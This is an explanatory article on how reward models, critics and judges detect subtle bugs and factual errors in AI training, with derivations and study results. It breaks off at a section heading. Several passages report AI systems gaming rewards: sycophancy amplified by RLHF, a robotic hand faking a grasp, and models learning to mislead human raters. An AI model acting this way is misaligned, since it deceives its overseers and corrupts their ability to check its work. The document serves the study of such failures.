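# Reward models and AI critics as detectors of subtle bugs and factual errors

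## What reward models and critic models are, and how error detection is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number rating how good the answer is. A critic model takes the same two inputs and writes a description of what is wrong with the answer. AI developers use both when they train chatbots and coding assistants, because a training run produces far more answers than people could read. Training can discourage only the mistakes that these models detect. If a reward model gives a program with a wrong comparison operator the same score as the correct program, training on that score will not discourage the error.

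### From ranked answers to a trained model

Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the steps. Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on example conversations until it answers questions. Next they sample several answers to each of many questions and have people rank them, usually in pairs. They then train a reward model on these rankings. The last step doesn't require a person to read anything. The language model, now called the policy, answers a new batch of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

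*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. The question is whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred GPT-4's answer. That answer was more up to date, but it was also longer and more careful in tone, and the label records only that it was preferred. Fitting a reward model means finding what the preferred answers have in common across many such pairs, which could be accuracy but could also be other features, such as length or a careful tone.

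The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_c$ the answer that the rater chose and $y_r$ the one that the rater rejected. The sign $\succ$ means "wins against". The reward model's score for answer $y$ to question $x$ is $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters that training can adjust, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two equal scores give a probability of 50%; a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the following loss as small as possible on average over all pairs:

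$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the two scores towards the rater's order. The formula contains no other information about which answer is better, so errors that raters miss distort the learned reward. When a rater overlooks a bug in the more readable of two programs and chooses that program, the loss falls as the buggy program's score rises.

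The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so no particular score separates correct answers from faulty ones. Researchers therefore often test reward models on pairs of answers and report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one (guessing gives 50%). Lambert also describes an exception, outcome reward models, which developers train on answers marked correct or incorrect and which output the probability that an answer is correct.

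With the reward model in hand, the policy's training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over questions and the policy's answers to them, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from before this step, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) a measure of how far the two differ in the answers they make likely, and $\tau$ the weight of that penalty. Liu and colleagues explain why the penalty is there: without it the policy can drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving.

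### Scores, written claims and verdicts

A critic, unlike a reward model, writes comments on the answer it evaluates. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which introduced OpenAI's CriticGPT, gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a function that opens a file only if the file is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's path starts with that string. The critic quoted the relevant line and commented that the check is insecure, because a user could get around it with a symbolic link or a directory with a similar name.

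Anyone can check that comment by creating a directory called "/safedir_old", asking the function for a file in it, and seeing whether the file opens. A reward model that reacted to the same flaw could only have returned a lower number, which might just as well mean that the answer was too terse. But a critic can also describe, fluently and in detail, a fault that does not exist, which researchers call a hallucinated bug. And a person or a rule must convert a critique into a ranking or a score before it can train anything.

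The remaining kind of detector is the judge, a general language model that developers prompt to grade or compare answers without training it specially for the job. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It instructs the model to compare two answers to one question, disregard their order and length, explain its choice briefly, and end with a code for the first answer, the second, or a tie. In practice, developers use judges and trained reward models for the same work, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) ranks both in a single table.

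A judge therefore produces a text and a verdict, and the two can disagree. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a test in which models had to accept or reject definitions, some with deliberate mistakes. Every model but one rejected at least 87% of the definitions with structural mistakes. The exception, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, rejected 48.4%, and it often named the flaw correctly in its reasoning but accepted the definition anyway. Its detection rate depends on whether one counts the reasoning or the verdict, and a training run that uses only the verdict loses the correct diagnosis.

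### What makes an error subtle

The following function should return the largest sum of any `k` neighbouring numbers in a list.

```python
def best_window(values, k):
    best = sum(values[:k])
    for i in range(1, len(values) - k):
        best = max(best, sum(values[i:i + k]))
    return best
```

With `k = 2`, the function correctly returns 6 for the list 5, 1, 2, 1, but for 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 5 instead of 7. The loop stops one step early and skips the last pair, so the range should end at `len(values) - k + 1`. Any test in which the largest sum comes earlier will still pass.

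Prose can contain the same kind of error, as in "After a meal the alpha cells of the pancreas release insulin, which prompts muscle and fat tissue to take up glucose." The only wrong word is "alpha", since beta cells release insulin. The sentence is as fluent as the correct version, so a reader who doesn't know which cells release insulin has no reason to suspect a mistake.

An error is subtle when the answer around it reads well, when the obvious tests miss it, or when a single word or operator separates it from a correct answer. Often all three are true. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) study language models that translate business problems into equations and solver code, where a rule such as "exactly two" can turn into "at most two". The solver may still find the same optimum on the example at hand, so the output passes the usual check, which compares that optimum with a reference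 value. For some of the models they evaluated, up to 31.1% of the outputs with a matching optimum still had a structural error.

Some errors can't be detected from the answer alone. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives an illustrative case of a database query that counts the sites in one state that hold a certain chemical. The query returns 2 instead of 213 because the organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago and now encodes the state in each site's identifier. A detector that reads only the question and the query has no information about this change.

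### Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 200 of them are faulty. A detector catches 30% of the faulty ones and flags 16% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Correct | 128 | 672 | 800 |
| Total | 188 | 812 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of faulty programs that the detector catches, here 60 of 200 (30%). The false-alarm rate is the share of correct programs that it flags, 128 of 800 (16%). Precision is the share of flagged programs that are faulty, 60 of 188 (32%). Of the 812 programs that the detector passes, 140 (17.2%) are faulty, compared with 20% without a detector. If training penalizes every program the detector flags, it penalizes about two correct programs for each faulty one.

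Precision, unlike recall and the false-alarm rate, depends on how common faults are. If 500 of the thousand programs were faulty, the same detector would have a precision of 65%; if 50 were faulty, its precision would be 9%. Precision measured on a test set that is half faulty is therefore a poor guide to the detector's precision on the output of a model that is usually right.

The two rates in the example come from *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which tested a language model that read each program eight times, with the findings pooled. Recall was 30% with eight readings and 10.7% with one. The sample had 110 faulty programs and 150 correct ones, and the confidence interval for the 30% ran from 20.0% to 40.7%. All the faulty programs had already passed the visible tests, so these figures measure recall on bugs that remained after the easy ones had been caught. In an exploratory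 comparison on 56 of the faulty programs, adding one sentence that told the model to look for what the visible tests do not cover raised the number of flags at one reading from 10 to 25. Flags on correct code also seemed to rise, by 12.5 percentage points, but the sample was too small to be sure. Recall depends on the prompt and the number of readings as well as the model.

Recall alone is misleading because a detector that flags everything scores 100%. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) compared several checkers on faults that researchers had planted. A judge built on a Qwen model caught 87.1% of the faults but also flagged 53.3% of the correct items. A set of automatic tests caught 47.7% and raised no false alarms. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from recall gives a rough measure of how well a detector separates faulty items from correct ones,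 and the tests score higher on it, 48 points to 34. High recall can come with far fewer false alarms than the Qwen judge raised. Five pooled votes from DeepSeek-V4-flash reached 93.2% recall with an 11.7% false-alarm rate on the same items.

False alarms can even be the larger problem. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of language models as reviewers of hardware-design code, twelve reviewers between them missed bugs 59 times and rejected correct modules 325 times. (Abbreviations are a trap here. The benchmark's "FAR" is the false *acceptance* rate, the share of buggy modules that a reviewer lets through, which is 100% minus recall.)

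A critic may flag a faulty program for a reason it has made up. This is a catch if we count flagged programs but a hallucinated bug if we count claims. McAleese and colleagues therefore asked raters separately whether each critique caught a particular known bug and whether it contained invented problems or nitpicks. They also found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the bug.

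### Planted and natural errors

To compute any of these rates, researchers need answers whose errors they already know. Inserting errors deliberately is the convenient way to get such answers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), for instance, uses four versions of each scientific paper, a clean one for measuring false alarms and three with inserted errors that range from subtle to blatant. The location and severity of every error are therefore known.

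Natural errors, which a model makes unprompted, take more work to use because an expert, a second model, or hidden tests (unit tests that neither the code's author nor its critic sees) must first find them. Recall is then measured only on the errors found this way. But natural errors are the ones a policy makes during training, so recall on them determines which mistakes training discourages.

Checkers can catch far more planted errors than natural ones. Venkat and Anjali audited a checker that decides whether to show or withhold a model's answers to questions about a database. They took correct answers by GPT-5.1 and planted eight kinds of error in them, 60 of each. The checker withheld between 70% and 100% of these, depending on the kind. It withheld only 43.7% of the answers that GPT-5.1 had gotten wrong by itself, and it also withheld 35.7% of the correct ones, so it barely told right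 from wrong on natural errors. A language model labeled the answers as right or wrong, and humans have not yet fully audited the labels, so the exact figures may change. The gap is fairly easy to explain, because the planted errors came from the same list of failures that the checks were designed to catch. For example, a rule against non-existent tables always catches a query to one, but GPT-5.1 rarely invents tables.

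Planted errors can be harder to find than natural ones, depending on how each set was collected. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to insert bugs that a critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Their natural bugs came from programs in which a human rater had already spotted a problem. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average. McAleese and colleagues call the difference between the two distributions a key limitation.

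Researchers who plant errors also choose how common each kind is. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) spread 100 planted errors evenly across its categories, and its author concedes that the kinds AI reviewers miss may be the most common or most important in real papers. A planted change also may not be an error. Of the 132 altered items in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, 24 were controls that a sound checker should not flag, and excluding them raised the recall of the automatic tests from 47.7% to 58.3%.

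Some test sets mix the two sources. For the factuality part of *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues combined ordinary answers with answers from models they had instructed to make subtle factual errors, so the score averages over both. Li and colleagues keep the sources separate. They use 484 clean items to measure false alarms, 1,266 items with inserted errors to test whether a detector locates the error, and 6,292 outputs from real models, all of which experts labelled by hand.

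## How missed errors enter a reward, in theory

A rater compares two answers to one question. The first is correct and plainly written, the second polished and wrong. With probability $d$ the rater notices the error and picks the correct answer. Otherwise the rater goes by style and picks the polished answer with probability $q$. The correct answer therefore wins with probability

$$p = d + (1-d)(1-q)$$

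If many such raters judge the pair, the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section averages to

$$-p \ln \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\ln\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's score. This is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, which means

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

So a reward model with enough data and capacity learns the log-odds of the raters' choices, whatever produced those choices.

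| Chance of noticing, $d$ | Correct answer wins, $q = 0.8$ | Score gap | Correct answer wins, $q = 0.5$ | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −1.39 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 44% | −0.24 | 65% | +0.62 |
| 0.6 | 68% | +0.75 | 80% | +1.39 |
| 0.9 | 92% | +2.44 | 95% | +2.94 |

With $q = 0.8$ and $d = 0.3$, the gap is $\ln(0.44/0.56) \approx -0.24$, so the wrong answer earns more reward even though three raters in ten saw the error. At $d = 0.6$, the gap is about $+0.75$. The gap changes sign at $p = 1/2$, where $d = 1 - 1/(2q) = 0.375$.

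With $q = 0.5$, a rater who overlooks the error chooses between the answers at random. Missed errors then shrink the gap, which weakens the training signal, but they can't reverse it, because $p$ never falls below one half. Misses can reverse it if they systematically favour one style. Even so, raters who always choose the polished answer when they miss its error ($q = 1$) still leave the correct answer ahead if they notice more than half of the errors.

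The same raters look much better when the correct answer is also the polished one, which then wins 86% of the time at $d = 0.3$, for a gap of +1.82. Suppose a reward model is trained on only these two kinds of pair and scores correctness and polish separately. It fits both gaps exactly with 0.79 points for correctness and 1.03 for polish. If the correct answers in a test set are mostly the better written ones, nobody would notice that the model rewards polish more than correctness.

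### Random noise and shared bias

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested the effect of random mistakes. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled 300,000 pairs of answers in place of human raters, and much smaller reward models were trained on its labels. In one version, they added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. As the number of comparisons grew, the quality gained by selecting answers with the small models still rose along the same kind of curve, with somewhat more scatter. They suspect that more data is needed to average out the noise. The result fits the case $q = 0.5$, since under their noise the labels still favor the better answer more than half the time in every pair, and are most likely to be wrong when the two answers are nearly equal.

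More data does not correct a bias that raters share. If raters with $q = 0.8$ and $d = 0.3$ judged the pair a million times, the fitted gap would still be about −0.24, only estimated more precisely.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version for whole populations of answers. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the argument applies to any fault that raters let pass. The result depends on the log-odds that raters choose a faulty answer over a sound one, averaged over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula can reproduce the raters' choices, the learned reward is higher on average for faulty answers exactly when the average log-odds are positive. If it can't, faulty answers still earn a higher average reward when the average log-odds are positive and large enough compared with the formula's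 fitting error.

An average over errors of mixed difficulty is a poor guide to how a reward model treats the subtle ones, because the average is taken over log-odds and a few extreme pairs can dominate it. Suppose raters choose the faulty answer 60% of the time in nine pairs with subtle errors, and 2% of the time in a tenth pair with a glaring one. The nine pairs contribute +0.41 each and the tenth −3.89, so the average is slightly below zero. The reward model then scores sound answers higher on average but still ranks the faulty answer first in nine of the ten pairs.

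Reversed gaps also occur in real reward models. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they sampled 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

### From the reward to the policy

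The penalty in the training objective is $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, which for one question is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence grows as $\pi$ moves probability to answers that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ seldom gives. Many papers write the weight $\tau$ as $\beta$.

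At the best possible policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain. This requires $r(x, y) - \tau \ln\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ to have the same value for every answer, and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. The odds of the correct answer against the wrong one therefore change by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\tau}$.

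At $\tau = 0.1$, the gap of −0.24 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 0.09. A policy that started with even odds ends up giving the correct answer 8% of the time. This shift raises its average score by 0.10 and adds only 0.04 in penalty.

Since $\Delta$ is the log-odds of the raters' choices, $e^{\Delta/\tau}$ is the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\tau$. At $\tau = 1$, a policy that started with even odds would match the raters' split of 44 to 56. At $\tau = 0.1$, the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power, so a narrow majority among raters becomes near-unanimity in the policy. When raters are good, the same amplification favors the correct answer, whose odds rise almost 1,900-fold at $d = 0.6$.

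How much this matters also depends on the starting policy. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in how often a fault appears is proportional to $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is its starting frequency. If the policy makes a particular mistake once in 10,000 answers, an elevenfold rise in the odds takes it to about once in 900. A reversed reward can make a mistake routine only if the policy already makes it fairly often. Real training only approximates this optimum and usually stops before reaching it.

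### Best-of-N and the top of the ranking

Best-of-N doesn't change the policy's parameters at all. It samples $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so the scores matter only through their order. Let $u$ be an answer's position among everything the policy might write, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the share of correct answers at that position. The winner lies below position $u$ only if all $N$ samples do, which has probability $u^N$. The chance that best-of-N returns a correct answer is therefore

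$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

As $N$ grows, the factor $N u^{N-1}$ puts more weight near $u = 1$. With 64 samples, almost half of the winners come from the top 1% of answers.

Suppose a reward model has $Q(u) = u$, so that 60% of the answers at the 60th percentile are correct and 90% of those at the 90th. Now suppose the top 1% are all polished answers with an overlooked error.

| Samples, $N$ | Correct without the defect | Correct with the defect |
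|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% |
| 10 | 91% | 81% |
| 64 | 98% | 51% |
| 256 | 99.6% | 8% |

The defect lowers pairwise accuracy only from 83% to 81%, a drop that most benchmarks would not reveal, but it makes best-of-64 about as good as picking an answer at random.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this integral in *Whether or Where?* to work out which kinds of scoring error cause such a decline. They first treat a score as the answer's true quality plus an independent error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, increasing $N$ keeps improving the winner's quality. If extreme errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, the improvement levels off. If the distribution has heavy tails, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible, the winner's quality eventually falls back to that of a random answer, because a very high score is then more likely to come from a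 large error than from high quality.

Reward errors are unlikely to be independent of answer quality when raters catch some mistakes and miss others, because wrong answers then get scores ranging from very low to very high. Gui and colleagues show that when scores vary most among bad answers, even normally distributed reward errors can make best-of-N do worse than random choice. In one simulation where best-of-N failed, rank accuracy was still 82.8%.

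Real reward models may be more reliable than the worst case the theory allows. On public pools of answers, where failures were rare and confined to code generation, a statistic computed from the top of the ranking predicted where limiting $N$ would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it about as well. The defect in the table above is possible, but in practice a reward model that ranks the top answers badly usually ranks the others badly too.

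### Over-optimisation

The rise and fall in the table's last column is an instance of over-optimisation: past some point, higher scores come with lower true quality. The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters define true quality and trained smaller ones, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its rankings. They then optimised against the small models and watched the large model's score. With $k = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gain in true quality followed

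$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = k(\alpha - \beta k), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = k(\alpha - \beta \ln k)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. For best-of-N the gain peaks at $k = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula on data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline set in later.

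Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Random noise alone does not explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent normal noise of equal variance, half of every rise in the score is a rise in true quality, so true quality never falls. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve quality at a given distance, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

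Aouad and colleagues have since related the safe distance to the amount of data. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. This suggests letting $K$ grow in proportion to $\ln M$, and no faster. When the number of comparisons is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising $M$ to the fourth power. The predicted growth with $M$ closely matched their noise-free experiments, which used from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. However, they tested only selection and reweighting of sampled answers and did not train a policy.

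In all of these experiments, the model that supplies the labels also defines what is correct. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up excludes mistakes by the labellers, and they recall a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without doing so. A reward model that copied its raters perfectly would show no over-optimisation by their measure, but it would still score the polished wrong answer 0.24 points higher. The harm from overlooked errors is additional to the harm these curves show.

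### When accuracy and usefulness part ways

It would be natural to conclude that a more accurate reward model always trains a better policy. For best-of-N this holds at the extreme, since no reward model can beat one that ranks every pair correctly. Reinforcement learning is different because the size of the score differences matters too. RLHF mostly uses policy gradient methods, which sample answers and shift probability towards those that score above average. In the simplest mathematical setting, with no KL penalty, the logit of an answer (the number that the policy turns into a probability) changes at the rate

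$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score.

If all the answers that the policy is likely to give score almost the same, the bracket is close to zero and the policy changes little, even if the reward model ranks the answers correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove this for language models in general. As the variance of the scores shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. They also show, for a simplified kind of policy, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost entirely inaccurate one.

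In their main experiment, they trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models. One ranked all answers correctly but gave them scores that were close together. It improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of a reward model's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the reward model with closely spaced scores, which they built to demonstrate this slow improvement. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. In longer runs, the inaccurate reward models could begin to lower true quality.

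For subtle errors, the size of the score gap therefore matters as well as the order. A reward model that scores a correct program 0.01 points above a nearly identical buggy one has perfect pairwise accuracy on that pair, but it barely trains the policy to avoid the bug.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask which scoring mistakes do harm. The rate above explains most of their answer. A wrong score on an answer that the policy almost never gives is harmless because $\pi(y)$ is tiny. A wrong score that stays below the average is usually harmless too, as long as the answer isn't among the best. A mistake can even help. In one of their simulations, the correct reward is 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others. When the mediocre answer is much more common at the start, the policy concentrates its probability on that answer and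 gets stuck there. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer −1 gets the policy to the best answer sooner.

A missed subtle error is the harmful kind. The policy often gives the flawed answer because it is plausible, and the answer scores above average because it looks fine. It can hold up training without outscoring the correct answer. Shang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small model to satisfy two constraints at once and gave half the reward for each. If one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one. When they rewarded only full success, the model could learn both. The theory assumes a very simple policy and exact gradients, but this experiment used neither.

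They also tried to use the theory to improve the accuracy measure for reward models by ignoring misrankings that should be harmless. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each. The revised measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. A reward model's benchmark score is therefore only weak evidence about the policy it will produce. The main experiments of both papers use another reward model, ArmoRM, to define true quality, so they don't count errors that ArmoRM misses.

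### Where the simple rater model fails

In the derivation, every error has the same chance of detection, but real raters tend to miss the same errors. Suppose they notice 90% of one half of the errors and none of the other half. The average $d$ is 0.45, which is above the threshold of 0.375, but with $q = 0.8$ the gap is +2.44 for the first half and −1.39 for the second. At $\tau = 0.1$, the odds of a correct answer fall about a millionfold when the error is in the second half.

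Adding raters also helps less when they miss the same errors. If three raters each independently notice 30% of errors and share what they find, together they will notice 66%, enough to turn the gap positive, but if they all overlook the same errors, they will still notice only 30%. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who asked a question also rates the answers, because that rater may share the misconception behind the question. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the same premise, that a reward model can learn annotators' biases and policy optimisation can then amplify them.

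The derivation also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the rater wrongly suspects a fault in the correct answer 16% of the time, the false-alarm rate from the example in the previous section, and goes by style when both answers or neither seem faulty. At $d = 0.6$ and $q = 0.8$, the correct answer then wins 59% of comparisons instead of 68%, and the gap halves from 0.75 to 0.37. Help that raises $d$ but also adds false alarms therefore widens the gap only if the gain from better detection exceeds the loss from those false alarms.

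Finally, $d$ falls as policies take on harder questions, because raters are less able to check the answers. Training penalizes the errors that raters notice, so those become rarer and the average $d$ over the remaining errors drops, even if the raters are as careful as before. The policy may also learn to make its errors harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people accepted a model's wrong answers more often after RLHF. So even if raters were above the threshold when they labelled a reward model's data, the model can end up scoring answers on which they would have been below it.

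## Planted bugs: critic models compared with human reviewers

If raters overlook too many errors, developers can try to help them notice more. OpenAI has tested this twice, first on summaries and then on code. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to write critiques of summaries and showed the critiques to people looking for flaws.

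### Critiques of misleading summaries

Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned a single model to write summaries, predict whether a summary has any flaw, and write critiques. Because one model learned all three tasks, it should be able to use the same knowledge to critique summaries as to write them. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In one example, the summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

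The main experiment used three summaries for each question. The model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect. Other people then looked for flaws in these summaries, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

People who saw the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone. But these counts would also rise if people accepted whatever the model suggested. The misleading summaries provide a check, because the person who planted the flaw could judge whether someone else had found it. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it, with a standard error of 5 points on each figure. The people who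 planted the flaws judged 73% of the unassisted critiques valid, and 71% of the assisted ones. Because assisted readers wrote more critiques, the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

An improvement of this size could matter for training. In the rater model from the previous section, with $q = 0.8$, the correct answer earns the higher reward only if raters notice more than 37.5% of the errors. At 27%, the flawed answer scores 0.34 points higher than the correct one, and at 45% it scores 0.24 points lower. But this calculation ignores false complaints about the correct answer, and the validity check covered only the misleading summaries.

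The result is weaker evidence for factual errors than for flaws in general. Most of the model's critiques pointed out omissions from the summary, and assistance only modestly increased the number of inaccuracies that people found. The largest increase was in minor flaws. Saunders and colleagues also acknowledge that the task was easy. People needed at most about ten minutes and had the source text in front of them, but they were told to read only as much of it as they needed, so some of the flaws they missed may have been in parts they hadn't checked.

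### What a model can recognise but not explain

A reward model only has to recognise that an answer is bad, but a critic must also say what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues compared these abilities by having a model write two answers to a question and then choosing between them in two ways. To measure recognition (or "discrimination"), they chose the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. To measure critique, they had the model criticise both answers, asked people whether each criticism was valid and how serious it was, and chose the answer with the less serious valid criticism. They compared the quality of the chosen answers with that of an ordinary sample, which shows how well the model generates answers.

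A perfect chooser would win 75% of comparisons against the first of the two answers. Half the time, the second answer is better and wins outright. The rest of the time, the chooser picks the first answer, which ties with itself, and a tie counts as half a win.

On summaries, models selected better answers by recognising flaws than by writing critiques, and the difference stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concludes that models can detect some problems that they can't or don't put into words. If so, a developer who relies only on critiques would miss errors that a score from the same model could have penalised.

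Saunders and colleagues also give a less interesting explanation. The model may have learned to identify labellers by their writing style and to predict more flaws in answers from some labellers than others, without detecting any particular flaw. Results were mixed on four artificial tasks with known solutions. Recognition did better on logic puzzles, but critique did better on addition and reading comprehension. The comparison also gives critique a slight advantage, because the model can offer a criticism that it rates as unlikely and leave the human checker to decide.

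McAleese and colleagues found the opposite pattern in part of their work on code. They trained models to distinguish programs with planted bugs from unaltered ones. Small models did badly at this, which suggests that the alterations left no obvious traces. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still named the planted bug about 54% of the time. A classifier can evidently miss errors that a critic describes correctly, so the ability to recognise an error does not simply limit the ability to explain it.

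### Planting bugs and training the critic

To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues started with questions and answers from the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They kept answers that were at least half Python code and used only the largest block of code in each. The rest of the process had five steps.

1. A contractor edits the code to introduce a subtle bug and describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
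2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the edited code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. They rate from 1 to 7 whether each critique names the planted bug, whether it misses other serious problems, whether it contains nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it is overall.
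4. The researchers fit a reward model to the overall rankings.
5. They train the critic, a model from the GPT-4 family, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

CriticGPT is itself trained with RLHF, and its reward model can make the same kinds of mistakes as any other. The planted bug makes the contractor's rankings of critiques more reliable because the contractor knows at least one thing a good critique should mention.

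The second step mostly removes bugs that the critic almost always finds. If a critic catches a bug with probability $c$ in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the bug passes the check with probability $1 - c^3$. A bug that the critic catches half of the time passes 88% of the time, and one that it catches 90% of the time still passes 27% of the time. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this step strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also replaced the critic twice during the project, so contractors first worked against ChatGPT and later against early versions of CriticGPT. No similar step removed the bugs that people find easily, which puts the models at a disadvantage in the comparison with human reviewers.

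Critiques of unaltered code can be hard to judge, although collecting them is simpler than planting bugs. Raters may not be able to check an obscure claim, or may not notice that all the critiques missed an important bug, and many answers have no serious bug to find. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code came straight from ChatGPT's training data. They agreed considerably more when the code had a planted bug and its description was available.

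McAleese and colleagues also trained critics using only the comparisons on unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that the noisier rankings produced a worse reward model. However, they used GPT-4 to imitate the human ratings in this test and did not repeat it with contractors, so the result is less certain than the main comparisons. It also applies only to the amount of computation they used, and more data might have averaged out some of the noise.

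### Searching for longer critiques

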